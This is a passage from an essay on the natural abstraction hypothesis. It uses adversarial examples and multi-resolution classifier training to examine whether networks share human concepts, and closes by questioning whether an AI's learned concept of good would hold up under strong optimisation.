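Comparisons of networks with brains and human judgments provide the best support for the fifth premise, that the shared abstractions are human ones. But people chose most of the test pictures, and ordinary pictures can fail to reveal large differences between a network's concept and a person's.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses image classifiers to illustrate the second problem. A classifier that labels ordinary apples correctly may, with high confidence, label an apple a toaster after someone adds noise that people can barely see. Its concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs but not on images altered in this way. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and rewarded consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers required changes that made sense to people. When a cloud was changed into a mountain,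 it gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow. When an elephant was changed into a dinosaur, it turned green and grew spikes.

The post concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent but depend on a constraint of this kind. A supporter of natural abstractions could answer that the constraint reflects a fact about the world. An elephant remains an elephant when it walks away and its image shrinks, so a learner that moves around would face the same constraint without an engineer imposing it. The experiment fits both readings, but it does show that a network can agree with people on nearly every natural picture and still have a different concept.

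This matters most for the concepts that people would want an AI system to act on. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that human goals are about latent variables in people's own models of the world, and that the natural latent conditions offer a way to find the corresponding variables in a network. That works only for natural concepts. Temperature is almost certainly natural and trees probably are, but goodness is much less certain. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the hope, inspired by models such as Claude Opus 3, that training has found a general concept of good. If that concept is merely convergent under current conditions, it could fail once a powerful system starts optimising for it.
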